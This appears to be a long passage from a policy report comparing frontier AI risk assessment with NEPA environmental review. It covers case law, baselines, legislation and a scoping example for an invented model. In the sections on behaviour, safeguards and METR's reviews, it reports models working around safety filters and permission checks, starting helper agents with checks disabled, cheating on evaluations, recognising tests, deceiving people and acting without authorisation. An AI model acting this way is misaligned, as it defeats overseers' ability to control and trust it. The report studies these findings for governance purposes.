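Electricity use is the easiest effect to estimate. On the assumptions used earlier, a 100 MW site with 2026 chips would take 25 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, using 60 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the power stations emit 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a gas plant emits, the run causes 24,000 tonnes of emissions. If the cooling system evaporates a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, the run also uses 60 million litres of water.

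A data centre can use far more electricity over its lifetime than any one training run. Woodlands Park, the 90 MW British project from 2025, would use about 790 GWh a year at full load, the same as 13 such runs. These estimates can be checked against meter readings later, but a bad input, such as the warehouse figure alleged in the Faribault case, can make them wrong from the start.

Attributing a site's electricity use to one model is harder because many models may share the chips. A reviewer could split the total in proportion to the hours each model runs on them.

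### Dangerous abilities

A useful indicator of hacking ability is the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of attack tasks, and has timed experts on more than a third of them. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models.

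The test was too easy for the next models. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest task in the set takes only 12 hours. The institute could still calculate a figure only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words).

UK AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and on a second, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten. Neither network had active defences, and the model started with access to each, so the results are better evidence about attacks on weak targets than on well-defended ones. An earlier version had done worse, so a finding applies only to the version tested. In July 2026 UK AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations,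 so a reviewer has to check how a model got its score.

Question-based biology tests cost little to run, but some are now nearly too easy to be informative. Frontier models score about 52 percent on a virology test on which experts score about 22 percent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). In April 2026 SecureBio, which builds such tests, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on its question-based tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer distinguish between models, although the hardest ones still do.

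None of this shows that a novice could do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, working in a real laboratory. About half had access to frontier models as well as the internet. The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without it.

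So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit from the models. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

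Measures of automated AI research are less developed. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the speed of the company's research was "in line with current trends". If research is already accelerating, however, a model can be in line with the trend and still bring a dangerous ability much closer.

### Behaviour and safeguards

Testers can count how often a model does something nobody authorised. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses. At ten million responses a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 cases, so a reviewer also needs to know how much people use the model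 and how serious the worst case was.

A review's findings also depend on which model the reviewer uses for comparison. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, so a reviewer could truthfully report either a decline or an improvement. Simulations can add evidence about rare behaviour. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is one reason to rate these measures as immature.

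Safeguards are easier to test because testers can compare a model with and without them. But if nobody gets past the safeguards in 500 hours, the reviewer learns only that doing so probably takes longer. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, the version of the same model with stricter safeguards, and accepted that the filters would also block some harmless requests. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, helped with offensive hacking without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

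Testers should also retrain an open-weight model and attack it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that even retraining on harmless data can accidentally weaken the safeguards.

### Work, markets, opinion and rights

These effects matter to many more people than weapons tests do, but the measures usually cover one use of a model rather than the whole model. UK AISI and the British government's Future of Work Unit ran a pilot study, published in February 2026, on how much AI raises workers' productivity in common tasks. Productivity does not determine employment, because if a model lets each clerk process 25 percent more claims, an employer could process more claims with the same staff or the same number of claims with 20 percent fewer clerks.

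To test effects on opinion, Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run influence campaigns against simulated people. The model's score was in the range for the second tier of the company's harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had probably become too capable for the test and the targets were not human.

A reviewer could assess market effects by estimating what share of a sector's software depends on one model. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products use the same few models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in every product that uses it. The reviewer could assess effects on rights by comparing error rates between groups, but only after choosing a use, such as hiring, because no single score covers all the uses of a general-purpose model.

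### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider measuring it generally sensible, partly because reviewers can compare two situations without knowing the absolute probability of a catastrophe. European transport regulators use a similar rule, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art.

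The baseline could be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Suppose that 2 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, that five successive models raise this to 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and that a regulator lets a model add no more than 3 successes per 100. Each model passes when compared with the one before it, because it adds only 2. If the baseline is the internet alone, every model after the first fails, since the second adds 4 and the fifth adds 10.

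*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. The choice can greatly change the apparent gain, as the hacking results show. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The gain is 73 percentage points when measured from that date, but the institute described the model's performance on this kind of task as "continued improvement" over the models available just before it.

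By October 2025, at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards and the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely verify a rival's abilities and safeguards. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second model with weak safeguards adds to the damage even if it has no new abilities.

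*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea of marginal risk. A naive calculation would make one company's marginal risk three to ten times smaller than the total, because there are only three to ten frontier developers. The post rejects that calculation with an example in which the fate of the world depends on whether the first company to build a deadly AI has aligned it well enough. Even on the naive calculation, a tenth of an unacceptable risk may still be unacceptable. That is a good reason not to use marginal risk as an excuse, but a reviewer deciding on a single release still needs to know what the release would change.

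The choice of baseline can also exclude risks from a study. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, leave loss of control and systemic risks out of their list of risks from open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes these risks worse than a closed release would. This is reasonable if the only choice is between open and closed release, but if the developer could also withhold the model, the study should include every risk that withholding it would avoid.

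Environmental reviewers handle the same problem with a "no action" alternative. At Early Winters, this included the smoke officials expected even without the resort. For an AI model, it would include rival models already in use and those other companies were likely to release.

A developer could then argue that withholding its model would only delay the harm. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable closed ones. A delay of that length can still be useful against hacking.

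Judges have also been sceptical of the claim that somebody else would cause the same damage anyway. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the bureau argued that refusing coal leases in Wyoming would not reduce emissions because other mines would replace all the coal. A federal appeals court found this unsupported, since a smaller supply would raise the price and reduce demand.

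A study of cumulative effects under NEPA could report both the effect a project adds and the total effect. An AI study could do the same by reporting the added risk relative to both a current baseline and a fixed one. It should also give absolute numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

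### What the law counts as catastrophic

Legislators have chosen a much shorter list of effects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will play a material part in:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"; or
- property damage or losses of over $1 billion.

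The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving "assistance that is not publicly available" to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

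*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses the same numbers, although an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to the California State Assembly. It counts "expert-level assistance" with the other four kinds of weapon but does not list cyber weapons. If a hacker directed a model to shut down a hospital's network and 60 patients died, the case might therefore fall outside the definition, because a human was supervising the attack.

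Both definitions leave out harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the loss would be $2 billion, but a court could treat the thefts as a million separate incidents. Neither definition covers unemployment, discrimination, political manipulation or water shortages as such, however severe. Neither lists automated AI research, which Anthropic includes among four catastrophic risks in its proposed framework. The House bill also excludes falls in share value.

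These definitions also contain baselines. Both exclude information that is already publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one. But the House bill refers to assistance "that is not publicly available" without this qualification. A developer could argue that help from any open-weight model is publicly available, and if a court agreed, the baseline would rise with every open release. Congress could prevent this by adding the same qualification to the House bill.

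The House bill also defines how much precaution is enough. The model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass on a simple calculation. The test counts all anticipated benefits but only catastrophic harms, so it could include higher productivity but not the resulting job losses.

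### A scoping document for an invented model

Suppose a company has trained Larkspur, a closed model, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to sell access to it as an agent that writes and runs software. A one-page scoping document for an impact assessment might read as follows.

*Decision:* whether, how and to whom the company should make Larkspur available.

*Alternatives:*

1. General release: anyone can buy access.
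2. Staged release: 100 vetted organisations get access first, and everyone else 60 days later.
3. Internal use only: the company's staff use Larkspur for research.
4. No release: the company stores the weights and nobody uses the model.

The review would use two baselines. The first is what people could do over the next year with other models if the company chose the fourth alternative, and the second is what they could do with the technology of January 2023.

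*Outside the study:* the electricity already used for training, because none of the alternatives can change it.

| Effect | Question for the study | Safety evaluation | Licensing decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | How much would running Larkspur add to local demand? | Drops it | Drops it |
| Cyberattack | How long an attack can it complete against a defended network? | Keeps it | Keeps it |
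| Biological weapons | How many more novices would succeed than under each baseline? | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Automated AI research | How much sooner would the company finish its next model? | Keeps it if testers can study internal use | Keeps it only if the law covers internal use |
| Unauthorised actions | How often do they occur, and how serious is the worst? | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Safeguards and security | How long do experts need to get past the safeguards, and could a criminal gang steal the weights? | Keeps it | Keeps it |
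| Work | Which programming jobs would change, and how quickly? | Drops it | Drops it |
| Markets | How many banks and hospitals would depend on Larkspur? | Drops it | Drops it |
| Opinion | Can it change the views of real people? | Keeps it in part | Drops it |
| Rights | In the likeliest uses, do errors fall more heavily on some groups? | Drops it | Drops it |
| Cumulative effects | How high is the total risk once Larkspur joins the models already in use? | Drops it | Drops it |
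| Benefits | What would users lose under each alternative? | Drops it | Keeps it if the law weighs benefits |

The last two columns assume an evaluation focused on severe dangers and a licensing law that uses a definition like the FRONTIER Act's. A broader licensing law could cover more rows. For example, the product review that Sanders's Moratorium Act requires would cover workers and civil rights.

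Staged release would mainly change the answers in the rows on misuse, because defenders would have 60 days to prepare. A developer can also offer different groups different safeguards, as Anthropic did in September when it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Internal use only would remove nearly all misuse by customers, but it would leave the risk of theft and could speed up the company's research as much as a general release would. A study that compared only general release with no release would not show these differences.

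## Can impact assessment handle new technologies and small chances of catastrophe?

Much of Larkspur's scoping document concerns effects that are unlikely, new or hard to estimate. American judges have dealt with such effects under NEPA since the 1970s, in cases about a new kind of nuclear reactor, engineered bacteria and a particle collider that two men said could destroy the Earth.

### A reactor programme still in development

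In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing the fast breeder reactor, which turns a common form of uranium into plutonium fuel while generating electricity. The commission predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much capacity as all the country's existing power stations. It agreed to write impact statements for individual test plants but objected that a study of the whole programme would force it "to look into the crystal ball".

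The D.C. Circuit ruled against the commission in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). Judge J. Skelly Wright held that NEPA covered the commission's research programme because developing the technology allowed private utilities to build breeder reactors, much as a permit would.

It was harder to say when the study was due. Early in the research, a study would be guesswork. Once the technology was ready, a study could be accurate but would come too late, because people who have spent billions on a technology feel compelled to use it. Wright told agencies to weigh four factors:

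- how likely the technology is to become commercially feasible, and how soon;
- how much they already know about its effects and the alternatives;
- how far the spending is closing off other options; and
- how severe the effects would be.

All four favoured an immediate study. The commission had already given Congress a cost-benefit analysis that ran past the year 2000, and Wright saw no reason why it could forecast the benefits but not the radioactive waste. He also suggested that agencies developing a technology check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a study was due, and give reasons if they thought it was not.

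The commission published a draft in March 1974, and its successor completed the study, according to the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Final environmental statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*. But in *Kleppe*, the 1976 coal case, the Supreme Court held that judges may not use such a balancing test to require a study before an agency has made a proposal. Wright's factors are therefore more useful to legislators deciding when an AI assessment should begin than to plaintiffs trying to force one.

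### Engineered bacteria

Some bacteria help frost form on plants. In 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans with a version engineered not to help frost form. They needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because the university took NIH money for genetic research. The agency's expert committee first voted seven to five in favour, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved the plan by 19 votes to none.

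Environmental groups sued, and in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) the D.C. Circuit considered whether NIH had properly examined the dangers. NIH had identified the spread of engineered organisms as a possible hazard in an earlier study, but in its record on this experiment it addressed that hazard in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. According to that sentence, few living cells would travel, and they would have difficulty surviving. Wright, again writing for the court, objected that NIH had never considered what those few cells might do.

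The judges upheld an order stopping the experiment until NIH wrote an adequate assessment. They lifted a wider ban on approving other releases, but told the agency to consider whether it should study such releases as a group. A unanimous expert vote was not enough without written reasons. A reviewer of an AI system would repeat NIH's mistake if they copied a developer's claim that few users would get past the safeguards but didn't ask what those users could do.

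Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but worried about the delay. He wrote that it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits crippled genetic engineering, and he pointed out that the plaintiffs had ignored NIH's invitation to comment. The experiment was due to begin in May 1984, but field tests of such bacteria did not start until 1987. The NEPA case, local opposition and a separate permit process all contributed to the delay.

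Private companies, by contrast, could choose whether to ask NIH to review their experiments. The trial judge in *Heckler* refused to stop NIH from approving those experiments because he doubted that he had jurisdiction. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported a ruling that NIH could review companies' proposals but did not have to. Developers can likewise skip testing by CAISI without breaking the law.

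The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did have power over companies' field tests, but under a pesticide law that required a permit. A judge upheld one such permit in 1986, according to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, had already injected the bacteria into trees on its own roof without permission. A rule that covers only formal release can miss earlier use like this, whether of bacteria or of an AI model.

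### Fear of an accident, and the end of the world

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other had been shut down for refuelling, and its owner later wanted to restart it. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first had to study the psychological harm to people who would live in fear of another accident.

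All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. He reasoned that the fear came from a risk, and that "a risk of an accident is not an effect on the physical environment". He also doubted that officials could distinguish people harmed by fear from people who disliked the decision. The reactor restarted in 1985.

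Rehnquist distinguished the harm caused by fear of an accident from the harm an accident itself would cause, which he called "an entirely different case". The commission had already studied several possible accidents. Under this ruling, an agency could ignore public anxiety about AI but might still have to study the risk that a model would help cause an epidemic.

His other example shows a more severe limit on NEPA. In it, strict new federal rules force many hospitals to close, and patients die as a result. NEPA would not require a study of those deaths, however many there were, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment. The same reasoning would exclude most job losses, fraud and political manipulation caused by AI.

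In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until American agencies had prepared an impact statement. They said its collisions might destroy the planet by creating a small black hole or starting one of two other runaway processes. A safety report from CERN, the European organisation that built the collider, had found no basis for concern.

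In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the physics. She ruled that U.S. involvement in the Large Hadron Collider was too small to be a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 percent, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Earlier courts had found shares of 6 and 10 percent too small.

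Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground, lack of standing. The Constitution requires a plaintiff to show an actual or threatened injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had only a speculative fear. The judges added that the lack of an American study would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that their orders could not bind CERN. Their short ruling is not binding precedent, but it applied ordinary rules of standing.

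Neither court treated the size of the alleged disaster as a reason to relax its rules. If the United States had paid for most of the collider and helped to run it, NEPA might well have required some study, although the physical danger would have been the same. NEPA is a poor way to select the most dangerous technologies for review because whether it applies depends on the government's involvement, not on the danger.

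### The rule on missing information

When a study is required, officials may lack information about the most serious effects. The White House council's 1978 rules required an agency to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get the information, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still wanted to proceed, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how likely the worst case was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), for instance, a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay.

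Critics replied that people can always imagine something worse. In 1986 the council dropped the worst-case requirement. An agency now had to state what information was missing, explain why it mattered, and assess the credible evidence. It still had to include catastrophic effects of low probability if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. It could leave out "pure conjecture", and a "rule of reason" limited how much it had to analyze.

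Including small chances of catastrophe makes sense because a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths. A study limited to likely effects would leave out that risk but include a certain loss of ten lives.

It is hard to decide what evidence is credible. The evidence that AI could help with biological weapons would probably qualify, because researchers have run trials with novices and Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5.1 could provide meaningful help. A permanent loss of human control is harder to classify. Testers have seen models deceive people and take unauthorised actions, but nobody has observed the whole path from such behaviour to a catastrophe. Officials could therefore disagree about whether that path is conjecture or whether the evidence for its first steps is enough to require a study.

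Very low estimates also need care because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure. A useful study would therefore include both the result and how confident its writers are in their method.

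Neither version of the rule now binds all federal agencies, because the Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn its NEPA regulations. The statute still requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but Congress did not say whether these include unlikely catastrophes. Each agency now follows its own procedures, so one could keep the 1986 wording while another drops it. Lawsuits cannot restore the worst-case requirement, because the Supreme Court held in *Robertson* that the statute does not contain it.

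Plaintiffs can still cite the older rulings on forecasting. In the breeder case, Wright wrote that an impact statement should show "the extent to which environmental effects are essentially unknown". He based this on the statute, before the 1978 rules existed. But after *Seven County*, judges will probably defer to an agency that decides a remote danger needs only a paragraph.

### Attacks by other people

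The closest precedents for the misuse of an AI model concern terrorist attacks. When a California utility wanted to store spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to study a possible attack, which it called too "remote and speculative". In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the commission could not rule out such a study altogether. The judges noted that the government was spending heavily to prevent attacks that the commission considered too speculative to study.

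New Jersey also wanted a study of a possible airstrike on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant, whose owner was seeking a licence for 20 more years. In 2009 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit refused to require one, which created a disagreement between courts, described in Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009). The judges relied on the Three Mile Island case and reasoned that an attacker's decision breaks the causal link between a licence and the damage. They added that the commission had no control over the airspace. The Supreme Court declined to hear the California case in 2007 and has not resolved the disagreement.

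The Third Circuit's argument about control is weaker for AI. A nuclear regulator can't stop an aircraft from hitting a plant, but a model's developer can filter dangerous requests, check customers' identities and keep the weights off the internet. If a regulator could require these steps, studying misuse would help it decide which ones to impose. But *Seven County* supports the Third Circuit's result, because it lets agencies leave other people's separate projects out of their reviews.

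The Ninth Circuit has also applied its rule outside the nuclear industry. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Navy had to address a possible attack on a site it was redeveloping in central San Diego. The fullest example is *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), about a California laboratory for dangerous germs. The department studied the threats of direct attack, theft by an outsider and theft by an employee.

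To assess the risk of a direct attack, the department used a "maximum credible event", an upper limit on what could plausibly go wrong. It borrowed an Army model in which a centrifuge releases almost 10 billion airborne germs and a single filter stops 95 percent of them. The laboratory had two sets of filters, each at least 99.97 percent effective. If they worked independently, at most about 900 of 10 billion germs would get through, compared with 500 million in the Army's model. An aircraft crash could wreck the filters, but the department argued that fire and exposure to the environment would kill many germs and that the laboratory held only small amounts. The judges accepted this reasoning without deciding whether the model was the best available.

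Such a limit would be much harder to find for an AI model. The laboratory stored its samples in two-millilitre vials, and a thief would have had to grow more of the germ. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit, and the damage would depend on the thief's skill and computing power.

For theft by an outsider, the department considered only how much risk the new laboratory would add. The country already had more than 1,350 laboratories of this type, many of them poorly guarded, so the department concluded that one more with armed guards would not significantly change the risk. The Ninth Circuit agreed. A developer could make the same argument about a model that is no more capable than its rivals. But if each new model is compared with the models that already exist, the total risk can grow a great deal without any review finding a significant increase.

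The department estimated the danger of theft by an employee in two steps, first considering whether anyone with access would want to steal a germ and then what the thief could do with it. Fewer than ten people had access, and all of them had been screened. A reviewer could use the same two steps for theft of a model's weights, though far more people might have access.

After the study, inspectors staged a mock attack on another part of the site, which held nuclear materials, and gave the guards the lowest possible rating. The department decided that this did not change its conclusions enough to require a supplement, and the court again deferred to it. The court had therefore required the department to study an attack but let it decide what counted as an adequate study.

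Secrecy restricts outsiders further. After the 2006 decision, the nuclear commission studied an attack on the fuel store but withheld sensitive details. The Ninth Circuit held in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011) that the commission did not have to share them with its opponents, even in a closed hearing. An AI agency would have similar reasons to withhold details of how a model could help make a weapon, so the public would see less of the evidence on the gravest danger than on others.

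### A privately trained model under existing law

Suppose a company trains Larkspur in its own data centre with its own money and wants to sell access to the model. A plaintiff would have to overcome four obstacles to force a federal impact study before release.

| Question | Most relevant cases | Likely answer for Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a major federal action? | The breeder reactor, the engineered bacteria and the collider | No |
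| Would it affect the physical environment? | Three Mile Island | Yes for an epidemic or a chemical spill, no for lost jobs or stolen money |
| Is the causal link close enough? | Three Mile Island, the terrorism cases and *Seven County* | Doubtful if a criminal has to act first |
| Does the plaintiff have standing? | The collider appeal | Probably not, if the injury is fear of a future catastrophe |

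The first obstacle alone would normally defeat the case. Voluntary tests by CAISI or the National Security Agency do not remove it, because the company needs no permission from either. A small federal grant probably would not remove it either. If the government paid $90 million towards a $1 billion model and had no say in its design, its share would be about the same as in the collider case.

Plaintiffs would do better challenging a federal programme to develop AI, or a lease of federal land for a data centre. The data centre's neighbours could show an injury from its noise or water use. But winning would probably get them a study of only those effects, since a judge could treat later misuse of the models as too remote to require study.

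A licensing law would change this, perhaps unintentionally, because each approval of a model would probably be a major federal action. NEPA could then require an environmental review as well, unless Congress exempted the licences. Courts have excused the EPA from NEPA in some cases where its own review already served the same purpose. If officials could instead block releases but did not have to approve them, letting a model through would be less likely to trigger NEPA, because courts generally do not treat a decision to do nothing as a federal action.

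### What a new statute could require

Congress could remove the first three obstacles by placing the duty to assess directly on developers and listing the effects they must study. The list could include non-physical harms and misuse by criminals, which would settle the question on which the Ninth and Third Circuits disagree, at least for AI. Congress could also use Wright's four factors to set the date of the first study, instead of waiting for a federal proposal.

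Standing is harder because it comes from the Constitution. Congress can give people a right to a proper assessment, but a private plaintiff in federal court would still have to show a concrete injury. Giving the main enforcement power to a public official, such as the attorney general, would be safer. The official might be reluctant to sue a favoured company, so Congress could let state attorneys general act too.

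The statute could also restore the 1986 rule on unlikely catastrophes and make it more specific. For each credible catastrophe, the developer could describe the steps leading to it, the evidence for each step, and a range for the probability or a statement that nobody can give one. If the developer claimed an upper limit on the damage, it would have to explain what enforced the limit, such as filters on a hosted model, which would no longer apply if someone stole the weights. Experts with security clearances, from outside both the developer and the agency, could read the secret parts and publish their opinion of whether the analysis was adequate.

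## How well can harm be predicted before deployment?

A developer who described the steps leading to a catastrophe and gave a range for its probability would be making a forecast. Environmental impact statements also consist largely of forecasts, and since the 1980s a few researchers have compared them with what happened after the projects were finished. The record for AI models is much shorter, but some of the faults found in environmental forecasts have already appeared there.

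### Audits of environmental forecasts

An American audit published in 1987 compared 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 impact statements with what later happened. The auditors found few forecasts that were clearly wrong and even fewer unforeseen effects. But only 30 percent of the effects were clearly close to the forecast, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. For example, a forecast that a highway will somewhat increase noise counts as accurate whether the noise doubles or barely rises.

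A 1991 national audit in Australia scored only forecasts that were important, quantified and testable. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 points. Accuracy averaged 33 percent where the effect was worse than forecast and 53 percent for the rest. If accuracy means the smaller of the predicted and actual figures divided by the larger, 33 percent corresponds to an effect about three times as large as the forecast.

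The two audits are compatible. Vague forecasts rarely turn out wrong, so auditors who accept them find far fewer errors than auditors who require numbers.

In a later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, researchers used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions about 28 projects. They could test only 488. They rated 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79 percent of the testable predictions but 44 percent of all 865.

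Forecasters do better where others have already studied the subject. *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* reported that the impact statement for Olympic Dam, a large mine in the South Australian desert, had confirmed or predicted more than 95 percent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded there after ten years of monitoring. The review of earlier literature was essential to the study, while the pilot field survey was of little value. Predictions about mammals were less accurate. The test was also fairly easy, since listing the animals on a site is simpler than predicting what a mine will do to them.

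Checks like these are rare. Lincoln Smith (1991) noted in *Environmental impact assessment* that scientists usually have to predict effects on aquatic life without testing their predictions. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, knows of only a handful of studies that have tried to verify predictions. Auditors can also check only projects where somebody kept measuring, and those may be better run than the rest.

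A bad outcome does not always mean the forecast was bad, because the developer may have failed to take the precautions it assumed. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, therefore audited compliance with the approval conditions separately from the accuracy of the predictions. It also audited the assessment procedure.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

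Anthropic now publishes regular forecasts about its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several dangers and makes eight main claims about one of them, misalignment. For instance, it argues that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every context is very unlikely. The company also says it could be wrong if abilities change suddenly as models grow, or if models recognise tests more often than its staff believe.

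In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

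A reviewer who finds a model safe mainly because it cannot yet do much harm could not simply apply that finding to a more capable model, even if the developer had kept every safeguard in place.

METR had raised related doubts before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but warned that Anthropic's tests could miss some misaligned reasoning. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The models had become too capable for the tests, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

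Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access, but this did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was trying to establish in November what models could do in July. A reviewer who has to judge a model before training has much less evidence.

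In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. The American auditors found much the same fault in impact statements. An auditor can score a phrase such as "very unlikely" only if the forecaster says what probability it stands for and what would count as the event.

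Cotra also doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk of losing control of AI even some months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. The proposed remedy is for outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. That will be difficult while companies can withhold evidence. In METR's assessment of automated research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

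### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

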